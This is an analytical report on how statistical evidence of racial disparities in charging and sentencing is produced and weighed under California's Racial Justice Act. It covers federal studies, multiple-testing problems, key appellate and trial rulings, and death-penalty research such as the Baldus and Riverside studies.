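Starr and Rehavi raised a more basic objection. The Commission compared people with the same "presumptive sentence", the bottom of the guideline range after adjusting for any legal minimum or maximum. That range depends on the charge, the plea bargain and the facts that the judge accepts, so it is a downstream variable. Starr and Rehavi linked the records of four federal agencies and compared people arrested for similar offences instead. They then ran both kinds of analysis on about 120,000 cases:

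| What the analysis held equal, besides criminal history, district, age and other factors | Black-white gap in May 2003 | Change by September 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| Arrest offence | 12.7 months | 2.1 months smaller |
| Final guideline calculation and mandatory minimum | 3.2 months | 3.3 months larger |
| The same, plus whether the judge departed from the guidelines | 0.9 months | 3.3 months larger |

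The gap grew with the guideline controls but not with the arrest offence. Given the standard errors, the gap in the first row could have shrunk by as much as 5.5 months or grown by as much as 1.4 months, so there is no firm evidence of a decline. The increases in the other rows are statistically significant.

Starr and Rehavi also explained why the results differed. Among people arrested for similar offences, Black men's guideline calculations started out more severe than white men's, but this difference shrank during the period. An analysis that controls for the guideline calculation leaves out that improvement. They call the reported growth in disparity an artefact of a flawed method. The table supports a slightly different reading, in which sentences for Black and white men with the same guideline calculation diverged, but the overall gap between similar arrestees did not measurably grow.

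The decline in the racial gap also depended on which crimes were included. Starr and Rehavi had left out a few offences, such as child pornography, for which the law changed during the period. Including them made the decline nearly three times as large and statistically significant. People arrested for child pornography and child exploitation were overwhelmingly white, so longer sentences for those crimes narrowed the racial gap without any change in how judges treated Black defendants.

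Schmitt and colleagues reply that the law requires judges to calculate and consider the guideline range, so a study that ignores it does not describe how they decide. They also doubt that arrest codes identify similar crimes, because a small fraud and a huge one can have the same code. In federal cases, prosecutors often help decide when to make an arrest, so the arrest offence may also reflect their influence. These are good objections to treating the arrest offence as a neutral starting point, but they don't make the guideline range neutral.

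Rehavi and Starr (2014), in *Racial Disparity in Federal Criminal Sentences*, found that Black men received sentences almost 10% longer than comparable white men arrested for the same crimes. Prosecutors' initial charges explained most of this gap, especially charges with mandatory minimum sentences. Schmitt and colleagues object that the main sample contained less than 20% of federal offenders and left out drug cases, which account for over three-quarters of cases with mandatory minimums. In a more limited analysis that included drug cases, Starr and Rehavi had found no significant gap after controlling for the final mandatory minimum.

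A later study, *Examining Policy Impacts on Racial Disparities in Federal Sentencing Across Stages* (McGilton, 2024), measured disparities in two outcomes at each of three stages: the charge, the guideline calculation and the sentence. It used data on 1,281,732 federal cases from fiscal years 1999 to 2021 and matched people exactly on age group, sex, district, year, education, type of crime and other factors. It matched on the guideline calculation only when studying the sentence, so disparities at the earlier stages remained visible.

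The team also looked for dates when gaps fell abruptly, and two experts rated how much each policy from the preceding two years might have contributed. This method is reasonable for generating explanations but weak for testing them, because almost any two-year period in federal criminal law includes a policy that could plausibly explain a drop. The project's report, *Looking Beyond the Sentence* (2023), recommends that researchers examine the whole sentencing process and study the influence of the US Attorney General and other lawyers more closely.

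### California's prisons after the reforms

Raphael, Bird and colleagues (2026) found that the gap between Black and white imprisonment rates in California fell by 47% from 2010 to 2024, and the gap between Hispanic and white rates fell by 31%. The California Policy Lab published their study, *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Prisons After California's Justice Reforms*, in November 2026. Crime had fallen, and the state had stopped returning most parole violators to prison, softened its three-strikes law and reduced some drug and property felonies to misdemeanours. Each major change in sentencing and prison policy had the largest effect on the groups with the highest imprisonment rates.

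The California Budget & Policy Center's *Despite Reforms, Racial Disparities in California's Prisons Remain Large* reports that disparities generally widened during the 2010s. A disparity can widen when measured as a ratio but narrow when measured as a difference over the same period. Suppose the Black rate falls from 2,000 to 1,050 prisoners per 100,000 people and the white rate from 300 to 150. The difference falls by 47%, from 1,700 to 900, while the ratio rises from 6.7 to 7. The difference is the better guide to how many people the reforms kept out of prison, and the ratio is the better guide to how unequal the groups remain.

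Neither figure can prove a claim under the Act, because neither compares similarly situated defendants. Because of the reforms, a lawyer who builds a cohort from 2010 and 2024 sentences may be comparing people sentenced under different laws. If the racial mix of defendants also changed, combining those years could create or hide a disparity.

### Experiments and random assignment

In every study so far, Black and white defendants' cases may have differed in ways nobody recorded. An experiment can remove this weakness. For *Race and Class* (2019), Robertson, Baughman and Wright asked 467 American prosecutors to decide how to handle an invented case. All the prosecutors read the same facts, but the researchers randomly varied the suspect's race and social class across four groups and told a fifth group neither. They detected no harsher treatment of Black or poorer suspects in felony charges,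 imprisonment or fines.

This is evidence that most prosecutors do not respond strongly to race alone, but it does not rule out a smaller effect. About 187 prosecutors would have read about a Black suspect and 187 about a white one, so the study could have missed a gap of up to about 10 percentage points in felony charging by chance. The prosecutors also knew they were in a study, and they worked from a short written account. In a real case, biased policing may already have affected the file, and a prosecutor may spend months bargaining over the case.

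Researchers can study real decisions in the some courts that assign cases to judges at random. Each judge should receive a similar mix of cases, including in facts that nobody recorded. Suppose one judge imprisons 50% of Black defendants and 40% of white defendants, while another imprisons 42% and 40%. With enough cases, differences between the two judges' defendants can't explain why the first judge's gap is eight points wider.

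In *Do Judges Vary in Their Treatment of Race?*, Abrams, Bertrand and Mullainathan (2012) used this method to study felony cases in Cook County, Illinois. They found that the racial gap in imprisonment varied between judges by more than chance would explain, but the gap in sentence length did not. As Starr and Rehavi point out, the judges may have differed in how they treated something correlated with race, such as criminal history, rather than race itself. The method also can't show which of two judges has the right gap, because both could be biased by different amounts.

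### One dataset, 29 answers

Starr and Rehavi got opposite trends from nearly the same cases, and Pina-Sánchez and colleagues got 31 different results from one set of federal drug sentences. In each study, a single team chose all the versions of the analysis. In *Many Analysts, One Data Set* (2018), Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues tested how much results vary when independent teams choose how to analyze the same data. The teams examined a similar question in football, whether referees were more likely to give red cards to players with darker skin.

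Twenty-nine teams analysed the same data, and their odds ratios ranged from 0.89, a slight disparity in favour of darker-skinned players, to 2.93, a large one against them. The median was 1.31. Twenty of the 29 teams found a statistically significant disparity against darker-skinned players. The teams used 21 different combinations of control variables. Neither their expertise nor what they had expected to find explained much of the variation.

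None of these teams had a client, but in a criminal case each side hires its own expert and can stop running analyses once one helps its case. A judge who sees one analysis from each side may therefore see results from opposite ends of a range like this one, without knowing where the middle is.

### Searching for a significant result

Even one analyst using one method will find false disparities after running enough tests. If race makes no difference, a test at the 5% significance level has a 95% chance of avoiding a false alarm. The chance that 20 independent tests all avoid one is 0.95^20, or about 36%, so the chance of at least one false alarm is about 64%.

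| Independent tests, with no true disparity | Chance of at least one significant result | Average number of significant results |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.05 |
| 5 | 23% | 0.25 |
| 20 | 64% | 1 |
| 58 (one for each California county) | 95% | 2.9 |

A defence lawyer would use only gaps that disadvantage the client's group, and about half of false alarms would be in that direction. Across 20 tests, this lowers the chance of at least one usable false alarm from 64% to about 40%. The chance is lower still if the cohorts overlap, as they would if the lawyer kept adjusting one set of filters, but it remains well above 5%.

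Even honest researchers can find apparent disparities by chance when they make many comparisons. Chien and colleagues report 80 results for Los Angeles, one for each combination of five crimes, four samples, two racial comparisons and two outcomes. They used 90% confidence intervals, so if race made no difference, we would still expect about eight of the 80 to show a disparity. The broad pattern for Black men is therefore more convincing than the largest single gap.

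Searching for statistically significant gaps also exaggerates real disparities, especially in small cohorts. Suppose a county has 50 Black and 50 white defendants, about half of whom face a felony charge, and the true gap is 5 percentage points. With so few people, only a gap of about 20 points or more would be statistically significant, so any significant result would be at least about four times the true gap. Chien and colleagues warn that comparisons across many counties and crimes will inevitably produce some greatly exaggerated gaps and some greatly understated ones.

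### Remedies for searching

The simplest remedy is for the analyst to record the county, years, offence codes, exclusions, outcome and test before seeing any outcomes by race. If the lawyer doesn't yet know what to look for, the analyst can search the cases from some years and then test the most promising disparity on cases from the others. Splitting the cases this way works well in Los Angeles, but a small county may not have enough of them.

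Plans often have to change, for example when a code turns out to include knife robberies. The analyst should then disclose every cohort tried, with its result and the reason for dropping it. Software can make this easy by saving each search automatically. If a lawyer tried 12 reasonable cohorts and 11 showed a gap of about 10 points, the full list strengthens the claim, but the judge also needs to know if only one of the 12 showed that gap.

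The analyst can also require stronger evidence from each test. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% cut-off by the number of tests, which keeps the chance of even one false alarm to 5% or less. The Benjamini-Hochberg method limits the average share of false alarms among the results that the analyst accepts. It ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and gives each a less strict limit than the last. The analyst finds the last p-value within its limit, then accepts that result and every one above it. Here are both methods for five invented tests:

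| Crime | p-value | Bonferroni limit | Benjamini-Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burglary | 0.004 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Assault | 0.011 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Stolen property | 0.024 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| Domestic violence | 0.039 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| Vandalism | 0.60 | 0.01 | 0.05 |

Four results are significant without a correction. All four remain significant under the Benjamini-Hochberg correction, but only the burglary result does under Bonferroni. If the legislature was more worried about missing disparities than about false alarms, as Chien and colleagues argue, Benjamini-Hochberg suits the Act better.

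Correcting for multiple tests requires deciding which tests to count. A lawyer who planned and ran only one comparison needs no correction, even if other lawyers are testing other charges. But if a platform scans every crime in all 58 counties and alerts lawyers to the largest gaps, the correction must cover every comparison in the scan, including those no lawyer saw.

Corrections make it even harder to detect a disparity in a small county. Pooling, or combining data from several counties or offences, can help, but Chien and colleagues caution that it makes the cases less similar. Careless pooling can also create a disparity. Suppose one county charges 80% of defendants with a felony and another charges 40%, each regardless of race. If the first has 80 Black and 20 white defendants and the second has 20 Black and 80 white defendants, the pooled rates are 72% for Black defendants and 48% for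 white defendants. An analyst can avoid this by measuring the gap within each county and then averaging the gaps.

Partial pooling keeps a separate estimate for each county but moves it towards the state average, with the most uncertain estimates moving furthest. In the invented small county with 100 Black and 50 white defendants, the gap was 14 points, with an interval from −3 to 31. If the average county has a gap of 4 points, and true gaps typically differ from that by 5 points, the small county's own data get about a quarter of the weight. The new estimate is 6.5 points, which is probably closer to the truth than 14. A judge could reasonably consider it when deciding on discovery. At a hearing, the prosecution could object that the Act concerns this county, while three-quarters of the weight comes from decisions made largely by prosecutors in other counties.

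## How California courts have judged statistical claims

When experts disagree about a disparity, a judge has few earlier rulings to follow. An Assembly analysis from spring 2026, posted by GovBuddy, includes a count by Assemblymember Kalra, who wrote the Racial Justice Act. In more than five years, lawyers had litigated four statistical claims to a conclusion, and a judge had found a violation in one. Kalra did not name the four cases. Staff of the Committee on Revision of the Penal Code knew of three by July 2025:

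| Case | County | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
| *People v. Windom* | Contra Costa | Violation found, May 2023 |
| *People v. Decuir and Mims* | San Francisco | Claim denied, June 2023 |
| *People v. Jenkins* | Orange | Claim denied, April 2025 |

Four rulings are too few to estimate a defendant's chances of success, and they don't include claims that failed earlier, at discovery or the prima facie showing. Appellate courts have mostly ruled on those two stages.

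### What it takes to get the records

In *Young v. Superior Court* (2022), a Solano County case, the California Court of Appeal held that defendants seeking discovery must give a plausible account of a violation. It adapted this standard from the test defendants must meet to see police officers' personnel records. In *Castro v. Superior Court* (2026), the Court of Appeal explained that the newer standard is easier to meet because defendants don't have to provide a sworn statement or link the records to a defence against the charge.

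A defendant who passes the test may still be refused some records, because the trial judge must also weigh how clearly the request describes them, whether the defendant could get them elsewhere, other people's privacy, any delay to the trial and the burden on the county. As of July 2025, according to the committee's staff, no appeals court had published a ruling applying these factors to a particular claim under the Act. Trial judges therefore have little guidance on how many years of data, or how many charges, to include.

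Some trial judges doubted that statistics alone could pass the test. In *McDaniel v. Superior Court*, the defence showed that the racial make-up of people charged with gang offences in San Mateo County differed from that of its residents. According to the California Court of Appeal (2025), the trial judge asked whether the right comparison was the county's gang members, and denied discovery because the figures lacked context. The judge's question was a good statistical one, but the defence would need records to answer it. The Court of Appeal held that an actual disparity in the county's charging was enough for discovery.

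An appellate panel in Santa Clara County reached a similar result in *Gonzales v. Superior Court* (2024), which concerned Latino people charged with resisting arrest. The judges thought the figures were too weak for a prima facie showing, but they called it circular to require better evidence from someone who was asking for that evidence.

*Castro* applied the same reasoning to a prisoner. Ruben Castro, a Hispanic man serving 25 years to life for a murder in Kern County, offered county statistics and three cases in which non-Hispanic people charged with murder received plea deals for voluntary manslaughter, which carries at most 11 years. The trial judge denied discovery because the Act does not mention plea offers. The judge also found no prima facie case, partly because the evidence against the other three was weaker.

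On appeal, the state's lawyers conceded that Castro's statistics were enough, and the court agreed. He cited the county's 2017 arrests, of which Hispanic people accounted for 42% and white people for 39%. Those percentages alone do not show a disparity, since they omit each group's share of the population, but he also had figures on murder charges, convictions and sentences.

The court also disagreed with the trial judge about plea offers. Only prosecutors can offer a plea bargain, so choosing whom to offer one is effectively a charging decision. Racial differences in offers could therefore help prove a violation. This matters because almost all convictions in California come from pleas. The court added that the three manslaughter cases alone would not have justified discovery, because they were not county-level data. *Castro* is unpublished, so lawyers generally cannot cite it in other cases.

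Courts also disagreed about when a prisoner could ask for records. The Court of Appeal required a prima facie showing first in *In re Montgomery* (2024), but another panel did not in *People v. Serrano*. The state Supreme Court dismissed its review of both cases on December 30, 2025, without choosing between them, after AB 1071 had settled the question in prisoners' favour.

Even so, some trial judges have been slow to grant discovery. In *People v. Lopez* (2026), another unpublished case, the California Court of Appeal reversed a San Diego judge who had denied Lopez's discovery motion for a second time.

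Statewide figures are much less useful because they don't show how one county's prosecutors behave. Horvitz & Levy, a law firm that follows the state Supreme Court, thinks the justices seem to agree that statewide disparities are not enough for relief. But another of the firm's posts says Justices Goodwin Liu and Kelli Evans would have appointed a lawyer for a prisoner named Mency based on statewide data about sentences of life without parole. The California Supreme Court (2025) was more receptive to county figures in November 2025, when it ordered the prison system to explain why Rodney Walker should not get a lawyer, given his statistics on Three Strikes sentences in Orange County.

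### Whether statistics are enough for a hearing

A defendant must make a prima facie showing to get a hearing. Under *Finley v. Superior Court* (2023), the judge must accept the defendant's statistics as true at this stage unless they are conclusory, unsupported or contradicted by the court's own records. Some judges have still preferred to avoid statistics. In *Bonds v. Superior Court* (2024), a trial judge set aside studies of racial disparities in traffic stops and granted a hearing on "the specific facts of the case".

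*Mosby v. Superior Court* (2024), a California Court of Appeal decision, is the leading case on whether statistics alone can be enough. Riverside County's district attorney was seeking the death penalty against Michael Mosby, a Black man accused of a drive-by murder who had two murder convictions from Los Angeles County. Mosby's first motion relied on studies of racial disparities in Riverside County's death penalty cases. The trial judge accepted the county-wide pattern but wanted evidence that a similar defendant of another race had fared better.

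Mosby's lawyers then described murder cases in which the district attorney had not sought death against white defendants. The district attorney replied to each example, including these three:

| White defendant's case, according to the defence | The district attorney's reply |
|---|---|
| Shot at people outside a house from a car, killing one; had a prior murder conviction | Acted out of revenge; had no history of violent crime or murder |
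| Killed three people and burned them | Problems with the strength of the evidence; unclear which acts were his and which his co-defendant's |
| Raped and strangled a woman; had a prior conviction for assault with a deadly weapon | Several other people were involved; problems with the evidence |

The trial judge accepted these explanations and again refused a hearing. The Court of Appeal ruled that he had considered them too early, because section 745 leaves it to the prosecution to offer race-neutral reasons after the defendant has made a prima facie showing. In the drive-by case, the two sides disagreed about whether the man had a prior murder conviction, which is the kind of dispute a hearing is meant to resolve.

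The court also held that "similar conduct" refers to what people did, not just what prosecutors charged them with, so a defendant needs some evidence about the facts of other cases. The court did not decide whether statistics could provide that evidence, because Mosby had also offered individual examples.

On the same day, the court ordered a hearing in *Austin v. Superior Court*, another death penalty case from Riverside County with similar evidence. Midpage, a legal research service, summarizes the ruling as requiring both statistics and comparable cases. A lawyer relying on that summary could miss that *Mosby* left the question open.

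In a separate opinion in *Mosby*, Justice Menetrez argued that statistics alone can be enough to get a defendant a hearing. In *McCleskey*, the US Supreme Court held only that a defendant could not win a case with statistics alone. Menetrez reasoned that if a California defendant could not even get a hearing that way, the Act would give less protection than the ruling it was supposed to reject. He added that regression can compare defendants who share relevant characteristics, which is one way to show that they are similarly situated.

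The argument from *McCleskey* is persuasive. An analyst can't control for a killer's motive if nobody recorded it, so the argument from regression depends on the data. But a judge can consider missing data at the hearing, and the standard for getting a hearing is only "more than a mere possibility".

The district attorney warned that every defendant in the county could file the same statistics and get a hearing. That concern is realistic, although judges could reduce the repetition by hearing similar claims together. Another concern is that prosecutors might seek the death penalty against more white defendants to even out the numbers, but doing so would be a decision based on race, which the Act forbids.

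Menetrez's opinion also affects what the prosecution has to explain. A district attorney might say that he sought the death penalty against Mosby because Mosby had committed other murders. That may explain Mosby's case, but it explains the county's racial gap only if Black defendants more often had such records. The sponsors of AB 1958, the failed 2026 bill, endorsed Menetrez's opinion and wrote that prosecutors must explain differences between groups rather than individuals. That reading is sensible for the Act's county-wide requirement. But the Act also requires that the defendant himself faced a more serious charge than similar people, and his own record is plainly relevant to that.

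In an April 2025 draft of AB 1071, the California Legislature (2025) cited Menetrez's opinion to support letting statistics suffice for a prima facie showing. Lawyers were still arguing the question that September, when the Fred T. Korematsu Center filed its brief in *People v. Henderson*, another Riverside case.

Claims that rely on individual examples without statistics have done poorly. The Sixth District Appellate Program's *RJA Cases*, a digest for defence lawyers, describes the claim of a Black man named Rogers, who cited cases in which other people had received lighter sentences. The court rejected his claim because nothing showed that those sentences were related to race.

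The sponsors of AB 1958 cited *Hernandez v. Superior Court* (2025) for the principle that judges should decide a claim on the totality of the evidence. In *Castro*, the appeal court similarly criticised the trial judge for comparing individual cases without considering the statistics. Under this approach, a strong statistical study could make up for few examples, and good examples could support a study of a small county.

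### How the defence won in Windom

In *Windom*, lawyers for four men accused of gang murder compared the cases of 89 people whom Contra Costa prosecutors had charged with such murders between 2015 and 2022. Prosecutors had alleged the gang special circumstance more often against the Black defendants in this group.

The two sides agreed on the counts, which came from the prosecution's own database. A law clerk for the defence checked them against the charging documents in each case, and the prosecution's forensic accountant got the same totals. The dispute was about what the counts meant. According to the Contra Costa County Superior Court, the prosecution made four main arguments:

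- There were too few cases for the gap to be meaningful.
- The Black and non-Black defendants might have done different things.
- The comparison should include two more non-Black defendants.
- Supervising prosecutors had considered only non-racial factors, such as the severity of the crime, the defendant's record and the strength of the evidence.

Judge David Goldstein found that the disparity was significant with or without the two extra defendants. He also found that the groups were similarly situated, reasoning that the supervisors had applied the same factors to everyone. This doesn't follow, since prosecutors can apply one standard to two groups whose criminal records differ. But the prosecution presented no evidence that the records differed, and Goldstein refused to speculate.

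To decide whether the defendants had engaged in similar conduct, the judge compared the elements of the gang special circumstance with those of a lesser gang enhancement that everyone in the data faced. The elements were nearly the same. He thought it impractical to make the defence prove the facts of all 89 killings because that would have meant dozens of small trials. His approach is convenient, but it can't distinguish the killing of one rival from the killing of three bystanders. Eight months later, in *Mosby*, the Court of Appeal read "similar conduct" as requiring some review of the facts.

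*Disparate Racial Impact of Discretionary Prosecutorial Charging Decisions in Gang-Related Murder Cases*, a law journal article about Kuluk, presents the odds ratio and the expert's testimony as proof of a statistically significant disparity. The counts do not support this claim, because the 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.62 to 3.36, so the data are compatible with a large disparity in either direction.

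The E-value is only 1.6, so a fairly weak confounder, such as a difference in how often the killings had several victims, could also explain the gap. The prosecution could have looked for such a factor in its own files.

Goldstein dismissed the special circumstance for all four men. They still faced murder charges, but could now hope for parole if convicted. If prosecutors had alleged the special circumstance against Black defendants at the same rate as others, about 26 of the 48 Black defendants would have faced it instead of 30. It isn't possible to tell from the statistics which of the 30 would have avoided it, and the Act does not require that proof.

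The ruling is more useful for understanding how these claims are litigated than for assessing the statistics behind them. Once Goldstein found a significant disparity, he held that the prosecution had to prove race-neutral reasons for it. The prosecution offered none and called no statistician. Prosecutors in another county could defeat a claim based on a similar table by presenting either race-neutral reasons or a statistician's testimony.

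### Why other claims failed

Fantasy Decuir and Lamonte Mims asked a San Francisco judge to dismiss the special circumstance of murder during a robbery. Greenwald's *SF Judge Grants Evidentiary Hearing in Racial Justice Act Motion to Dismiss* reports that their motion was believed to be the first of its kind to get an evidentiary hearing. They lost in June 2023, less than a month after the defence won in *Windom*. Jenkins lost in Orange County two years later.

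According to the committee's staff, the judge in each case rejected the expert's methodology and faulted the defence for not giving individual examples. The staff did not say what was wrong with the methods, and the *Jenkins* judge ruled orally. The demand for examples conflicts with *Windom*, where Goldstein did not require any. As of July 2025, no appeal court had reviewed the merits of any of the three rulings, so the conflict remained unresolved.

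*People v. Jimenez* (2025) gives more detail about what can go wrong with a statistical report, although that claim failed before a hearing. It concerned special circumstances for murders committed during other felonies in Santa Clara County. The Court of Appeal called the defence report "logically infirm" because its authors had left out necessary data that were apparently available, without explaining why. As a starting point, the court wanted three things:

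- a clearly defined group of everyone charged with murder in the relevant place and period;
- the people in that group who also faced a special circumstance;
- the racial make-up of both groups, compared with that of the general population.

Suppose a county charged 200 people with murder, 40 of them Black, and alleged a special circumstance against 60, of whom 18 were Black. The rate of special-circumstance allegations is 45% for Black defendants (18 of 40) and 26% for the others (42 of 160). An analyst who looked only at the 60 special-circumstance cases could say that 30% involved Black defendants, but could not calculate either rate.

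The population figure is less useful. If 5% of the county's residents were Black, Black people would be heavily over-represented among those charged with murder, but this would not show whether prosecutors treated them differently after charging them. The court recognised that a judge might need more than its full list, such as the type of special circumstance, the other felony or the facts of each killing. A defence lawyer should therefore get these details during discovery, before an expert writes a report.

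### The state Supreme Court's rulings of June 2026

The state Supreme Court first interpreted the Act on June 1, 2026, in four death penalty cases: *Bankston*, *Barrera*, *Demolle* and *Chhuon*. According to the Daily Journal, the disputes were about what prosecutors had said in court. In *Demolle*, the majority found that calling a Black defendant a "wolf in sheep's clothing" did not violate the Act. But the California Courts Newsroom's *California's Racial Justice Act Goes to Court* (2026) reports that the court overturned another man's death sentence after a prosecutor compared him to a Bengal tiger.

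*Bankston* is the ruling most relevant to statistics. Justice Leondra Kruger wrote that language implicitly appealing to racial bias does not require a reversal if the prosecution proves beyond a reasonable doubt that it was harmless. She limited this rule to cases tried to judgment before the Act took effect. The limit matters because the Act's own exception for harmless violations in old cases also covers only biased conduct and language.

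Prosecutors may nevertheless ask for a similar rule in statistical cases, because California's constitution allows courts to set aside a judgment only for a "miscarriage of justice". Such a rule would be hard to apply. To show that a charging disparity was harmless, a prosecutor would presumably have to prove that this defendant would have faced the same charge if he had been another race. The case would then depend on the individual charging decision, which is what the Act's statistical route was designed to avoid.

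None of the four rulings decided whether statistics alone can support a claim, how large a "significant difference" must be, or how firmly the prosecution must prove its reasons. Lower courts still have to decide these questions.

### AB 1958 and its defeat

AB 1958 would have answered two of those questions. Its text, posted by GovBuddy, would have made several changes to statistical claims:

- A defendant could rely on statistics, on other evidence or on both.
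- Once the defence established a violation, the judge would have to order a remedy unless the prosecution proved that race-neutral factors more likely than not explained the disparity.
- The prosecution would have to disclose its explanation and supporting documents before the hearing.
- Analysts would compare groups of people whom prosecutors could have charged, or judges could have sentenced, in similar ways.
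- Sentencing claims would compare people who had engaged in similar conduct, even if their convictions were for different offences.
- The Act would expressly cover plea bargaining and diversion, which lets some defendants avoid a conviction by completing a programme.
- Defendants could obtain data that the prosecution had already disclosed in another case, unless the data were irrelevant.

Kalra argued that few claims had been completed because the rules were unclear and data were missing. The California Innocence Coalition, which supported the bill, said that sharing data between cases would save courts from repeating work. Data sharing was probably the bill's most practical idea, and it would also let the other side check an analyst's results.

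A prosecutor could have won by showing, for example, that the group with harsher charges had injured victims more often, and that the gap in charges disappeared among cases with similar injuries. The California District Attorneys Association therefore overstated the requirement when it objected that prosecutors would have to prove that racial bias did not exist. But the objection has some merit where the files are old or prosecutors did not record their reasons, because a prosecutor who had a legitimate reason could still lose.

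The association also warned that evidence "couched as 'statistics'" might not be properly challenged, since there was no agreed source of data or method of analysis. The lack of an agreed method is a real problem, as the two defeats over methodology suggest. But prosecutors could still have called their own experts under the bill, and a judge would have had to find the defence evidence convincing before asking prosecutors for an explanation. The association's other objections included undefined terms, the cost of more litigation and the effect on victims of reopening old cases.

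The bill passed two Assembly committees, by votes of 6 to 2 and 10 to 4, before it failed on the floor on May 28, 2026. Section 745 therefore still counts a disparity only if "the prosecution cannot establish race-neutral reasons" for it. A judge can read those words as Goldstein did in *Windom* and require the prosecution to prove its explanation. Another judge could accept a plausible explanation with less proof, and nothing in the Act clearly forbids that.

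## Racial statistics in death penalty cases

Researchers have studied racial disparities more closely in death penalty cases than in almost any other part of American criminal justice. Murder cases have longer files than robbery cases, so an analyst can control for more facts. Much of the recent work in California follows methods that the law professor David Baldus and his colleagues developed in Georgia.

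### The Baldus study

The statistics that the US Supreme Court found insufficient in *McCleskey v. Kemp* came from two overlapping studies in which Baldus, George Woodworth and Charles Pulaski examined Georgia murder cases from the 1970s. For the larger study, they sampled 1,066 of 2,484 people convicted in Georgia of murder or voluntary manslaughter. Law students filled in a long questionnaire about each case, mostly from the state parole board's files.

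Justice Powell's opinion gives the raw rates of death sentences:

| | White victim | Black victim |
|---|---|---|
| Black defendant | 22% | 1% |
| White defendant | 8% | 3% |

Defendants in Georgia were much more likely to be sentenced to death if the victim was white, and most killers were of the same race as their victims. As a result, 7% of white defendants received death sentences overall, compared with 4% of Black defendants, so a comparison by defendant's race alone would have suggested that Georgia treated white people more harshly.

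The team recorded more than 230 non-racial factors and tried many models. In the best-known model, which controlled for 39 factors, killing a white person multiplied the odds of a death sentence by 4.3. The defendant's race made little difference, with a multiplier of 1.1. Powell wrote that people who killed white victims were "4.3 times as likely" to receive a death sentence, which confuses odds with probabilities. If someone would have had a 50% chance of a death sentence for killing a Black person, the model implies an 81% chance for killing a white person. A 1% chance would rise to about 4%, so Powell's wording is nearly right only when the chance of a death sentence is low.

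Baldus also ranked the cases by how aggravated the killings were and found that race mattered most in the middle of the range, where prosecutors and juries had a real choice. In that range, 34% of white-victim cases and 14% of Black-victim cases ended in a death sentence. The racial difference disappeared in the most aggravated cases. Baldus placed McCleskey's case in the middle range, so the figures for that range were more relevant to it than a statewide average.

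The federal trial judge, Owen Forrester, rejected the study. His main objections to the data were that:

- when a file did not show whether a factor was present, the researchers generally treated it as absent;
- the files often lacked important facts, such as plea offers and problems with witnesses' credibility;
- prosecutors and jurors may not have known everything that the questionnaires recorded.

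These were reasonable concerns, especially the one about missing facts. Forrester also complained that the models were unstable, because adding 20 factors to the 230-factor model sharply reduced the statistical significance of race. This objection is weaker because adding many factors to a model makes its estimates less precise even when the disparity is real.

His last objection misinterpreted R², the share of the variation in outcomes that a model accounts for. The 230-factor model had an R² of just under 0.5, and he concluded that it failed to predict the outcome in half of the cases. If half of the defendants had an 85% chance of a death sentence and the rest had a 15% chance, a model that assigned these exact chances would predict 85% of outcomes correctly, but its R² would be only 0.49. The Supreme Court did not settle any of these disputes, because it assumed that the study was valid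 and still ruled against McCleskey.

### Jury strikes in North Carolina

North Carolina's Racial Justice Act of 2009 let people facing the death penalty, including those already on death row, use statistics as evidence of racial bias. The most influential evidence concerned jury selection, in which lawyers may reject, or "strike", some potential jurors without giving a reason. Catherine Grosso and Barbara O'Brien of Michigan State University studied prosecutors' strikes in 173 capital proceedings. Prosecutors struck about 53% of eligible Black jurors and 26% of other eligible jurors, and the gap remained after the researchers controlled for factors such as jurors' reservations about the death penalty.

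Jury strikes are easier to study than death sentences because there are thousands of them and one lawyer makes each one. But the study could not show that a different jury would have spared a particular defendant.

In 2012, Judge Gregory Weeks relied on this evidence to reduce four death sentences to life without parole. The legislature narrowed the law that year and repealed it in 2013, but the state's Supreme Court ruled in 2020 that the repeal did not cancel claims that prisoners had already filed. In February 2025, a judge ruled on one of those claims, filed by Hasson Bacote, and found that race had affected jury selection in his case and death sentencing in Johnston County. The governor had already commuted Bacote's sentence to life without parole, so the ruling matters mainly for other prisoners with similar claims.

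### The Riverside County studies

Riverside County has 6% of California's population but produced more than a third of the state's new death sentences from 2015 to 2019, according to the ACLU (2026). The sociologist Nick Petersen studied the county for defence lawyers in a 2021 report, which is included in the Office of the State Public Defender's *Exhibits to Petition for Writ of Mandate* (2024). He combined the district attorney's list of murders committed between 2006 and 2019 with court dockets and state data on victims. He then examined whether prosecutors alleged a special circumstance, whether they filed a death notice (a formal statement that they would seek death), and whether the jury returned a death verdict.

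A later report contains the best-known Riverside estimate. The Fred T. Korematsu Center for Law and Equality cites it in a brief for Paul Henderson, whose appeal concerned whether statistics alone are enough to get a hearing. A heading in the brief states that Black defendants were 2.98 times as likely as similarly situated white defendants to face special circumstances. The estimate covers only one kind of special circumstance, murder during another felony such as robbery, and the brief later explains that 2.98 is an odds ratio. If 20% of comparable white defendants faced the allegation, the estimate would imply about 43% for Black defendants, a little more than twice the rate. The published standard error gives a 95% confidence interval of about 1.3 to 6.9, so the disparity is unlikely to be due to chance alone, but its size is very uncertain.

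The model used 894 observations and controlled for:

- the victim's race, age and sex, and relationship to the defendant;
- the weapon, the location and the numbers of victims and defendants;
- any felony that could support the special circumstance, and the number of charges other than murder;
- whether prosecutors had alleged an enhancement for a prior record, and whether the case was still pending.

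Several of these are downstream variables, because prosecutors decide which other felonies and enhancements to charge, so controlling for them could hide part of the disparity. The measure of criminal record is also poor. The court dockets did not contain full criminal histories, so Petersen used alleged enhancements instead. In the model, people with such an enhancement had about half the odds of facing the special circumstance. A longer record is unlikely to protect a defendant, so the variable probably reflects how prosecutors choose among allegations.

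The prosecution argued that, without the facts of each killing, nobody could tell whether Black and white defendants had acted similarly. It also said Henderson had not identified anyone of another race who had committed a "similarly heinous" crime and avoided special circumstances. The first objection has some merit, since "robbery" can include both planned executions and panicked shootings, but a judge could weigh it at a hearing. The trial judge refused to hold one because Henderson had offered no individual comparisons.

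Petersen had tried to answer the objection about facts with a second study. It used 113 probation and presentencing reports that the prosecution had produced under a court order, which detailed aggravating and mitigating facts. The odds of facing any special circumstance were 3.1 to 4.4 times as high for Black defendants as for white ones, depending on the model, but the results were not statistically significant. The Korematsu Center treats this as confirmation, although the sample came from the same cases as the first study. The prosecution stressed the lack of significance, but 113 reports are too few to settle the matter either way.

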